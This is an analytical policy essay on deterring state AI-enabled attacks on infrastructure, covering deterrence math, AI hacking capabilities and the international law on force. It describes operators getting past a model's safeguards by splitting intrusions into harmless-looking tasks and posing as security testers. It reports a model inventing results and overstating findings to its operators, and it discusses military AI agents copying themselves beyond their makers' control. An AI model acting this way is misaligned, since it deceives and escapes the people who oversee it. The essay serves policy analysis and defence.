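# Deterring States from AI-Enabled Attacks on Infrastructure: Agreed Penalties and the States Outside the Agreement

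## The proposal and the idea of deterrence behind it

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by convincing them beforehand that it will fail, or that the harm they suffer as a result will outweigh the gain. Governments use it to prevent ordinary crime and nuclear war. Some now want to use it to prevent computer attacks on critical infrastructure, the power, water, telecommunications, health and financial systems whose failure endangers life or the economy. Under one version of the proposal, states would agree in advance on a penalty for any government that carries out such an attack using artificial intelligence for a substantial part of the work. In the gravest cases, they would treat the attack as an act of war.

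Suppose that in January a state uses a group of AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to attack the electricity network of a country with which it has a dispute. The agents break into the control systems and black out a region of two million people. Hospitals switch to generators, water pumps stop, and some people die of cold before engineers restore the supply on the fourth day. The previous summer, the victim and eleven allies had signed a pledge that any government that did this to one of them would lose access to the banks of all twelve, and that the allies would consider a military response if people died. The attacking government did not sign the pledge, and it denies involvement.

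The pledge had to deter the attack in December, while that government was still deciding whether to launch it. Its success depended on whether officials there believed the allies would find out who was responsible, all agree that a four-day blackout crossed their line, and shut a large trading partner out of their banks over it.

### Where the proposal comes from

Different people have proposed different parts of this scheme. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, advocates the severe penalty. In *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, her testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 13 January 2026, she argued that the United States should treat cyberattacks by foreign states as a type of warfare. She pointed to two episodes from 2023. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps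 attacked American water plants, and researchers raised renewed alarm about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had gained hidden access to water, power and port systems. Specialists use the term pre-positioning for gaining such access and keeping it in reserve to disrupt those systems later.

Harding wants Washington to announce that it will treat a cyberattack that endangers life like any other attack on civilians, and will assume that every cyberattack on critical infrastructure has a destructive purpose. She argues that the penalty should come from outside the computer realm because the United States refuses to attack civilian infrastructure and so cannot respond to a blackout by causing one. A proportional response would therefore be severe and probably economic or military. Her policy is for the United States alone and covers cyberattacks in general, without treating AI separately.

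The White House took up part of this two months later. Its cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 includes the sentence "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm". In CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, Harding welcomed the strategy as a version of what she and her colleagues had recommended. But she thought it offered too few resources and practical steps, and found it odd that it named no adversary.

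The idea of an agreement among states developed separately. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another Washington think tank, published a proposal for a treaty banning cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and invited the European Union in particular to take the lead. Siebens and Pytlak (2025) come closer to proposing agreed penalties in *Beyond Denial*, a Stimson Center study. They want states to set out in laws, treaties and declarations which actors, actions and thresholds concern them, and to develop shared "red lines" and frameworks for responding. The responses they list are sanctions, criminal indictments, diplomatic measures and countermeasures. Countermeasures are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful but that international law allows a wronged state to take to make the wrongdoer stop.

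*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applies the idea of deterrence to AI. It draws on interviews with senior experts and a workshop whose 14 participants placed a "national AI deterrence strategy" among the ten most important priorities in the field. The strategy is meant to deter states from stealing or sabotaging American AI systems, for instance by copying the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The winter blackout is a different kind of attack because the attacker uses AI as the weapon.

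Gekker and colleagues' reasoning still applies here. They argue that a government with no declared policy may let attackers off lightly, or may improvise a response after the event and risk escalation without having had the chance to prevent the attack. They would have the government write two documents: a detailed, largely classified plan to guide officials, and a short public declaration that is deliberately less specific.

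That deliberate vagueness is hard to reconcile with a pledge that fixes the penalty beforehand. Defenders of ambiguity argue that attackers are more careful when they do not know what will trigger retaliation or what form it will take. Siebens and Pytlak lean the other way, writing that a government that wants to deter "everything" is almost bound to fail, because deterrence requires both sides to have similar ideas of what is unacceptable. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, recommend a balance between ambiguity and clear signals. They start from a scenario close to the winter blackout, asking how Britain and its allies could deter another attack if a state's cyberattack caused sustained disruption and a sustained threat to life in Britain. They note that nobody has yet carried out a catastrophic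 nationwide cyberattack.

The phrase "act of war" makes the proposal more dramatic but not much more precise. It does not appear in the UN Charter, the treaty that governs when states may use force. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids the "use of force" between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack", but how severe a cyberattack must be to count as either is disputed. In politics, a head of government largely decides what counts as an act of war. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017) reported that when the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about acts of war in cyberspace, the Pentagon answered that the President would decide on the facts of each case. Marcel Lettre, then an undersecretary of defense, wrote that officials should look closely at attacks that cause significant loss of life, injury, destruction of critical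 infrastructure or serious economic harm. He added that no cyber activity against the United States had so far qualified as an act of war.

An answer like that keeps a president's options open and leaves a potential attacker unsure of the response, but it can leave the president's own advisers unsure too. Harding told the subcommittee that when CSIS ran wargames about a massive cyberattack on American territory, the players had no shared idea of what counted as an act of war or a proportional response. One player favoured responding proportionally, "as soon as we figure out what a proportional response is".

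### Denial and punishment

There are two main ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail or to achieve little. For a power grid, that means separated networks, spare equipment and crews who can restore supply by hand, so that an intruder who spends a year getting in causes only an hour-long blackout. Deterrence by punishment threatens to penalize the attacker afterwards, without changing the attack's chances of success. The pledge in the winter example is a threat of punishment.

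Governments have put most of their effort into denial, and advocates of punishment think the results have been disappointing. Siebens and Pytlak accept that defence is essential but argue that it deters less than policymakers assume, because attacks continue. They note that Microsoft reportedly blocks 600 million cyberattacks on its customers every day. That figure shows that many attempts are still made despite good defences, but it is weak evidence of whether defence deters governments, because it combines common crime with state operations and nobody knows how many attacks there would be without the defences. Hurel and Mott argue that if a country relies wholly on withstanding attacks, the attacker faces no political consequences for trying.

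### When a threat is enough

Glaser (2011) states the underlying rule in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security*: an attacker holds back when it expects to lose more than it gains by attacking. The expected loss depends on how much harm the defender would inflict in return and how likely the attacker thinks retaliation is. Strategists call that likelihood the credibility of the threat.

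For a cyberattack it helps to split the likelihood in two, because the victim must first work out whom to punish. Let G be what the attacking state gains, p the chance that the victim and its allies correctly blame it, c the chance that they then carry out the penalty, and L the loss that the penalty causes. The state attacks when

G > p × c × L

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Every quantity is the attacker's own estimate, so even a sincere threat from the allies will not deter an attacker who does not believe it.

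In a simple example, a state would gain 10 from an attack and the agreed penalty is 100, in the same units. The state thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be correctly blamed (p = 0.6) and a 30% chance that the allies will then act (c = 0.3). The expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18, which is more than the gain, so the state holds back. If its estimate of the allies' resolve falls to 10% (c = 0.1), the expected penalty falls to 6 and the state attacks, although the agreed penalty is still ten times the gain. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected penalty equals the gain at c = 1/6, or about 17%.

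Agreeing on the penalty in advance could help. Allies who have publicly committed themselves should find it harder to back out, and if the attacker sees that, its estimate of c goes up. Threatening a worse penalty is less reliable, because c tends to fall as L rises. Suppose the allies triple the penalty to 300 by threatening war instead of sanctions, and the attacker considers them only a tenth as likely to carry it out as in the first case (c = 0.03). The expected penalty is then 0.6 × 0.03 × 300 = 5.4, lower than before.

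Denial lowers the attacker's expected gain. If better defences halve the attack's chance of success, that gain drops from 10 to 5, and even the weak threat worth 6 outweighs it. A country that hardens its grid can therefore deter attacks with a less believable promise from its allies.

The attacker's gain also changes with circumstances. Harding warned that China's access to American systems could let it disrupt life around the bases from which US troops would leave for a war in the Pacific. In peacetime a blackout there might be worth little to Beijing. In the first week of a war it might be worth 50 on the same scale, and then, with p still at 0.6, a penalty of 100 would deter Beijing only if it put the chance of punishment above 83%. A pledge that works in peacetime may therefore fail in the crisis it was meant for. The rule also assumes that a government weighs gains against losses and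 fears a small chance of a large loss no more than its expected value warrants. Leaders who fear large losses more than this can be deterred by a smaller threat. Leaders firmly committed to a course of action may be nearly impossible to deter, as Siebens and Pytlak acknowledge.

A threat of punishment also carries a less obvious promise not to punish a state that complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a coercive demand succeeds only if the target believes it will be punished if it defies the demand and spared if it complies. The political scientist Reid Pauly illustrated the point to Harvard's Belfer Center with an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling: shouting "Stop or I'll shoot" at someone implies that you will not shoot if they stop.

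The same numbers show why this matters. Suppose the state already expects to lose 12 to sanctions that its rivals will keep in place whatever it does. An attack raises its expected loss from 12 to 18. The attack now costs it only 6 more than good behaviour, less than the gain of 10, and so it attacks. (A state that expects to take the blame for other people's attacks is in much the same position.)

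The steps a government takes to make its threats severe and believable can also convince the target that it will be punished even if it complies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*. Harding's plan faces this problem. She wants the United States to retaliate for an adversary's overall pattern of behaviour rather than for single attacks. This addresses a real weakness, since an attacker can otherwise keep each operation too small to provoke a response. But a government that expects punishment for what it did last year has less reason to hold back this year, unless someone also tells it what would end the punishment.

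### What has to work

Hurel and Mott describe a school of sceptics who doubt that anyone can deter states in cyberspace at all, because thresholds are unclear, attribution is slow and retaliation is unconvincing. Another school, whose members favour constant low-level contest with adversaries over threats, still accepts that ordinary deterrence holds for cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack. The disagreement is therefore narrower for a lethal winter blackout than for everyday intrusions. Even in that case, five things have to work before an agreed penalty can deter a government:

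1. A threshold. The allies and the potential attacker need roughly the same understanding of which acts bring the penalty. A blackout that kills people is the easy case. Hidden access that nobody has yet used is a hard one, and Hurel and Mott note that Western governments reportedly maintain such access too.
2. An identified culprit. Someone has to trace the attack to a government, with enough confidence and soon enough for a dozen allies to act on the finding. This is p in the formula.
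3. A penalty that hurts. L is the loss as the attacking leadership feels it, which may be far smaller than the figure in a press release about sanctions.
4. Credibility. The attacker must expect the allies to go through with it. Punishing a large state costs the punishers money and exposes them to retaliation, and Siebens and Pytlak observe that policymakers are often unwilling to bear those costs.
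5. Reach over outsiders. The government behind the blackout had signed nothing, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. A threat needs no consent from the state it targets, so the allies could punish an outsider anyway, within the limits of general international law. What they lack is its acceptance of where the line runs, and they may have a harder time persuading other countries to join in the penalty.

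## What AI adds to a state's attack on infrastructure

A power company normally runs an office network, which handles email, billing and documents, and a control network, which operates breakers, turbines and pumps. To black out a region, an intruder has to break into the company's systems, spread to the control network, learn how that particular plant behaves, make the machinery do something harmful, and stay hidden long enough to finish. By late 2026 AI systems could do much of the breaking in and spreading with little help. There is progressively less evidence of what they can do as an attack gets closer to the machinery.

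### The stages of an attack

Intruders get in by deceiving a person or exploiting a flaw in software. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of trend at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure that the model had become much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, so extra searching may explain much of the rise. In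 curl, a code library that many people had already audited, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Once inside, the intruder collects passwords and moves from machine to machine. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this skill on simulated networks. One simulates a small corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April, reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May, reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. However, AISI cannot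 say whether the model would get through a well-defended network, because nobody defends the simulated ones and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

At the next stage, which is specific to infrastructure, the intruder has to know what a command will do at that site, such as which breaker feeds the hospital or how far the pressure can rise before a safety valve opens. AISI's second simulation tests some of this knowledge. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview never reached the industrial part because it got stuck on the ordinary computers in front of it. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies*, the company's own account, reports that its AI agent completed 32 of 34 challenges in a 2025 industrial-security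 contest. Contest challenges are designed to be solvable, however, and a real plant may have decades of undocumented modifications.

Causing physical damage is harder still. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, count a 2022 attack on an Iranian steel mill as one of only three in which intruders used computers to destroy equipment. The attackers checked the plant's cameras to see that the floor was clear, then spilled molten steel and started a fire. They needed deep knowledge of steelmaking. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, judged AI weakest at this last stage, because an agent has to decide for itself what to do in a messy setting. AISI's industrial simulation is the best evidence of progress since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers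 misuse of Claude up to August, gives a vaguer hint. It describes criminals who had broken into an energy company with AI's help and claimed that they could remotely control the car chargers in its customers' homes.

AI has helped intruders stay hidden. Anthropic describes a group of Russian spies whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. Attackers used to need days to get around a new detection rule, and this group had largely automated that work. But the spies were using a commercial model, which left a record of their activity with Anthropic, and the company shut them down.

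### Models that nobody can switch off

An attacker can avoid that record by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines, but it gives up some ability by doing so. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put its predecessor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 well short of the strongest closed American models.

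Z.ai's own numbers look better, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% on a test called CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI considers that test essentially saturated, meaning the leading models already score about as high as anyone can, so a lead on it is weak evidence of greater hacking ability.

The safeguards on open-weight models offer less protection than their lag in ability. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A government that wants to avoid leaving records of its attack with an American company would therefore have to use models about half a year behind, or perhaps less if it has access to unreleased models at home.

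### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The intruders got into a handful of them. They had built a program that split each intrusion into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own, and assigned these to separate copies of Claude. They also posed as staff of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests.

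Anthropic estimates, partly from the pace of the requests, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The requests reached several operations a second, far too fast for a person typing. In one typical sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. People still made the decisions for which a government would have to answer. They chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the selection of data to take.

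Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors would be more serious in an attack on a control system, where a wrong guess about a valve could expose the intruder or cause unintended damage.

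Anthropic says that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign, but it published no evidence for this and did not say who the operators were or how it traced them to a government. It is also unclear whether company logs could persuade a dozen allied governments. The campaign was espionage, and Anthropic reports no disruption. But it found signs that the operators had passed lasting access to other teams. A state could later use such access for sabotage, as American officials fear with Volt Typhoon.

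### What states did with AI in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 account describes Russian spies who targeted more than 20 ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They used AI to build phishing sites, run parts of the intrusions and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also spent several days taking apart a stolen drone vision system, and worked out its design and who its suppliers were. An attacker would need a similar skill to study a power plant, though an operating plant is harder to analyse than a finished product. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group, citing a Russian-speaking operator and the choice of targets, among other reasons.

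Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covers more countries. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. Suspected Russian operators hid malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations inside AI-written filler code. However, the first exploit for a previously unknown flaw that Google believes was developed with AI came from criminals. Google adds that hostile users, like other users, mostly use these models for research and troubleshooting. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that open-source AI agents had carried out an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported.

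Bahrami and colleagues describe a slightly older case, the closest to an attack on infrastructure. A Chinese group used Claude against Vietnam for nine months and compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic judged that the purpose was to collect intelligence.

These reports come from companies that see only the use of their own products, which a careful state would avoid. They also count every kind of use together. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic caught misusing Claude, 67.3% used it to write malware and only 6.5% to move around inside a network, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The autonomous campaigns were therefore a small part of what Anthropic saw, though probably the part that matters most for infrastructure.

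### The digital ceiling

Cyberattacks have so far done less in war than strategists once feared. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it also launched cyberattacks on the country's communications and energy systems, but Ukraine recovered quickly. In January 2026 a cyberattack briefly cut power in Caracas as American forces moved in. It was well timed, but special operations troops decided the outcome. Bahrami and colleagues use the term "digital ceiling" for this limit on cyberattacks, whose effects were temporary, reversible and hard to synchronise with other military action.

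The scholar Lennart Maschmeyer argued that speed, intensity and control work against each other in cyber operations. An attacker in a hurry knows the target less well, and so does too little damage or more than it intended. A routine update can also close an attacker's hidden access. A government that reveals a cyber weapon to frighten an enemy also shows the enemy what to repair.

Bahrami and colleagues think these limits come from the people doing the work, who can watch only so many targets and write only so many tools. An AI system could monitor a target continuously, keep several ways in, and replace any that closed. It could also find new flaws so steadily that a government would lose little by revealing one, and could then make threats with cyber weapons much as it does with missiles.

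One proposed way to test the claim that cyber damage is always temporary is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If repair crews can restore eight substations a week and the attacker disables five, most of the power stays on. If AI lets the attacker disable twelve, the backlog grows by four every week, even though each fault is as easy to repair as before. The four-day blackout in the winter example would then last as long as the attacker could sustain the attacks.

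The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that no complete public example exists. Their best case is a series of operations against Iran that they attribute to Israel. One disabled about 80% of Iran's petrol stations in October 2021, and another disabled about 70% in December 2023, after Iran had two years to prepare. They reason that human staff could not maintain hidden access to so many sectors. But the Israeli AI they document processes intelligence and helps choose targets for airstrikes, and the 2021 attack came before today's AI agents. The petrol station attacks may show that a skilled human team could already increase the maximum scale of an attack somewhat without AI.

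### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can use AI too. In a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37% a year earlier, and repaired 68% of them. Google's Big Sleep agent identified a flaw that attackers were about to use, and detection and repair took 48 hours in total. Palo Alto Networks, a security company to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview, reported that the newest models had done a year's worth of test intrusions in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. If AI repairs flaws as fast as it finds them, a state that adds AI to its attacks will spend more without gaining an advantage.

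Bahrami and colleagues consider this reply but still think the attacker has the advantage for now. The defender has to protect every entry point, while the attacker needs only one. The attacker can also start running an unrestricted model on its own machines right away, whereas a water company has to get a defensive model through procurement and compliance first. Institutions have not yet worked out how their defensive practice should change.

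Infrastructure is also vulnerable because security fixes can take a long time to install. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. Browsers usually update themselves soon after a fix is published, but a turbine operator may have to wait for the next planned shutdown, which can be months away. AI-assisted defence will therefore probably help software makers before it helps utilities, and in the meantime each published fix may help attackers find the flaw it repairs.

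### Military agents that act alone

In all the campaigns above, people set the targets. Dubber and Lazar worry about what happens when a military leaves that to AI too. They use the term "military AI cyber agents" for systems that plan and carry out whole operations without supervision. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, but they thought the remaining work was mostly joining existing tools together.

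They expect states to build such agents because threatening electricity, fuel and water supplies is a powerful means of coercion. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", a term borrowed from nuclear strategy, and retaliate automatically if an enemy kills a country's leaders or cuts the country off from the internet. That might appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. An automatic response also leaves little doubt that the threat will be carried out. This raises c in the earlier formula, which advocates of agreed penalties want to raise by other means. However, damage to an undersea cable might look enough like an attack to trigger retaliation.

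Dubber and Lazar's larger fear is that the state would lose control of its own weapon. Unlike a stray drone, which runs out of fuel, a software agent could copy itself to other machines, split itself into pieces across many countries, and rebuild whatever defenders deleted. Nobody could be certain of having removed every copy. The agent would already have the means to attack infrastructure, because its makers would have designed it to do so.

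They answer three objections:

- **Such agents would be too fragile.** They reply that network traffic is orderly and labelled, unlike a battlefield. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 were a few hundred kilobytes each, could not adapt at all, and still did more than $14 billion of damage.
- **Defenders would notice a large model copying itself.** They reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from well-resourced companies without timely detection.
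- **States could ban them.** They reply that inspectors could not verify a ban, because a government that discloses its exploits destroys their value, and that code leaks in a way that uranium does not.

The worms are a weaker precedent than they seem. They spread easily because they were tiny, whereas an advanced AI model is very large and needs powerful chips to run. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model split across computers with unreliable connections would run slowly, but they expect engineers to solve this within a few years. AISI's later results support their forecast about planning long attacks, but those results don't show whether a model could survive in pieces on other people's computers.

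### What changes for deterrence

Attacks are becoming cheaper. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Governments could probably always afford to cause a blackout, but skilled people are scarce. If AI lets a state prepare twenty attacks with the staff it once needed for one, the state has more to gain from attacking. It can also carry out many small attacks, each too minor to trigger the allies' penalty.

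AI is enabling more actors to mount complex attacks. Anthropic found a lone activist, several criminals and a state spy each running campaigns against many victims that would recently have required a skilled team. CyberScoop highlighted another of Anthropic's cases, in which Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for producing exploits. When only a few governments could mount complex attacks, an attack's complexity helped investigators narrow the list of suspects. Anthropic now considers that clue unreliable, which lowers the attacker's estimate of p, the chance that the victim will correctly blame the attacker.

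AI also leaves officials less time to decide. In Anthropic's account, one criminal group went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, while Anthropic took ten days to map the 2025 espionage campaign. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reported that the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have warned that AI is speeding up attacks. In the winter example, the blackout was over on the fourth day, so the twelve allies might have had to choose between acting before they knew who was responsible and punishing an attack that had already ended. The attacker's officials have less time as well, and an operator who spends a few minutes reviewing hours of the AI's work may approve an attack based on something the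 model made up.

Finally, an AI agent may attack without an official ordering it to. Dubber and Lazar see two ways this could start: a government releases a military agent that then goes wrong, or the agent copies itself out of its development environment. If such an agent shut down a foreign water system, no leader would have weighed the gain against the penalty. The threat of a penalty could still make a government more careful about building or releasing the agent. But a government that expects punishment for its software's accidents too has less reason to hold back deliberate attacks, which is the assurance problem again.

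## When an attack counts as an act of war

The allies in the winter example promised to consider a military response if people died. Whether they could lawfully carry out that response depends on how international law classifies the blackout. The law ranks hostile acts between states by gravity, and the graver the act, the more the victim may do in response.

| Category | What it covers | What the victim may do |
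|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly act | Hostile conduct that breaks no legal rule | Protest, and take retorsion: unwelcome but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid |
| Breach of sovereignty or non-intervention | Interfering with systems on another state's territory, or coercing its government over matters it is free to decide | All of the above, plus countermeasures |
| Use of force | Harm comparable to that of a conventional use of force | The same, in most governments' view |
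| Armed attack | The gravest uses of force | All of the above, plus force in self-defence, alone or with allies |

Governments disagree about what breaches sovereignty. The Tallinn Manual, in which independent experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations, contains a rule against operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The Hoover Institution's *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty* counts this rule among the manual's most discussed. The United States reads the law more narrowly. In a 2016 speech, Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that a remote operation on computers in another country does not in itself break international law, particularly if it has little or no effect there (Visek 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*). The 55 members of the African Union disagreed in 2024, holding that spying through computers violates sovereignty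 even when it does no harm.

Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate, and the wronged state must end them once the wrongdoer has stopped and repaired the harm. They may not be used to punish, so if the allies want their agreed penalties to punish a government, they have to use steps that are lawful in themselves.

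Many economic penalties are lawful however the attack is classified. In the 1980s, the United States ended aid to Nicaragua, cut its quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90%, and then imposed a full trade embargo. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention, although it held that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. The twelve allies could probably close their banks to the attacking state on the same basis, unless a treaty guaranteed that state access. Seizing its government's deposits would be harder to justify.

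### The Nicaragua judgment

The UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" in Article 2(4), but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Because the wording differs, a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to use force in return.

The International Court of Justice dealt with that gap in its 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels who wanted to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, and for mining Nicaraguan ports. The United States answered that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, and accused Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador. The court used "scale and effects" to distinguish armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser ones. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack, but supplying rebels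 with weapons is not, although it may still break the ban on force.

The judgment makes it harder for an alliance to respond together. The court held that acts short of an armed attack justify proportionate countermeasures by the victim but "could not justify counter-measures taken by a third State". On that reading, if the blackout fell short of an armed attack, eleven of the twelve allies could not take countermeasures, only steps that were lawful anyway. Some governments want a more permissive rule, and Estonia said in 2021 that a response may be individual or collective.

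The court also considered timing and the conduct of the supposed victims. American operations against Nicaragua began in 1981, several months after El Salvador's army had defeated the rebels' main offensive, so the court found them unnecessary. El Salvador did not publicly say that it was the victim of an armed attack, or that it had asked for American help, until August 1984. An alliance that plans to rely on self-defence therefore needs the victim to say promptly that it is under armed attack and to ask for help.

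### The Tallinn Manual and Schmitt's criteria

Cyberattacks, mostly from Russian territory, swamped Estonia in 2007. Government lawyers could not readily say whether Russia had used force, according to Schmitt and Pakkam's *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024). Two years later, the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, Estonia, brought together the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual. They published it in 2013 and a longer edition in 2017.

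The German government notes that the manual states neither NATO's position nor that of any government, but governments have followed it. Schmitt and Pakkam found that every state to address the question judged a cyber operation by its consequences, and that none had objected to the scale-and-effects test. Schmitt edited the manual and so has a stake in its success, but the national positions are public and support this finding.

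The experts reasoned that every armed attack is also a use of force, so the court's test could serve for both thresholds. A cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Opening a dam above a town by computer is like bombing it. The comparison gives less help when nothing breaks and nobody dies. For such cases the manual has a list of factors, which grew out of criteria that Schmitt proposed in 1999:

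- Severity: how much harm the operation does to people and property, how widely and for how long.
- Immediacy: how soon the harm follows. Harm that comes at once leaves no time to negotiate.
- Directness: how few steps separate the operation from the harm. *Elements of Use of Force* distinguishes this from delay, since a weapon can do direct harm long after someone uses it.
- Invasiveness: how far the operation penetrates systems that the victim protects.
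- Measurability: how clearly the victim can identify and count the effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) notes that this is particularly hard after a cyberattack.
- Military character: whether armed forces carry out the operation or benefit from it.
- State involvement: how closely a government directs it.
- Presumptive legitimacy: whether the law normally permits acts of that kind. Propaganda and economic pressure are normally lawful, so an operation that resembles them looks less like force.

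The experts also listed contextual factors, including the political climate, the attacker's record, the nature of the target and whether the operation seems to prepare the way for military action. The factors are not added up into a score. Only severity can settle the matter by itself, and the weight of the others depends on the circumstances.

The list of factors is a forecast of what governments will consider when deciding whether an attack counts as force, and each government chooses which factors to use. Denmark has adopted most of the list. Sweden and Singapore mention fewer factors, and the African Union has added its own, such as the location of the targets. An attacker planning a blackout therefore has to guess whether the victim's government will make the political judgment that it counts as force.

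### What governments have said

The CCDCOE keeps a collection of national positions, which it compares in CCDCOE's *Self-defence* and CCDCOE's *Use of force*. Several Western governments have said what would make a cyberattack an armed attack:

| Government | Position on what counts as an armed attack |
|---|---|
| Britain (2018) | Death and destruction on the scale of a conventional armed attack, for instance from interference with a nuclear reactor |
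| France (2019) | Substantial loss of life, or considerable physical or economic damage |
| Netherlands (2019) | Consequences comparable to those of conventional weapons. No international consensus exists where nobody dies and nothing breaks |
| Germany (2021) | Destruction, injury and death, including indirect deaths, judged in their strategic context |
| Norway (2021) | Possibly, severe damage to critical infrastructure or its disablement |
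| United States (2021) | Any unlawful use of force, which an operation would probably be if it caused death, injury or significant destruction |

The United States holds that any unlawful use of force is an armed attack, so it may respond with necessary and proportionate force. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position an outlier because no other state has publicly adopted it for cyber operations. Members of an alliance that includes the United States could therefore agree that an attack was a use of force but disagree about whether they may lawfully respond with force.

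European states disagree about attacks that stop systems working without physically damaging them, as attacks that cause blackouts usually do. Italy called it "controversial" to treat loss of function alone as force, but saw a case for doing so because modern societies depend heavily on computers. It listed disruption of critical infrastructure among the results that could make an armed attack. Ireland thinks loss of function could be enough, but only in exceptional circumstances. Finland requires death, injury or substantial material damage. There is even less agreement about purely economic harm, and only France has said outright that it could amount to an armed attack.

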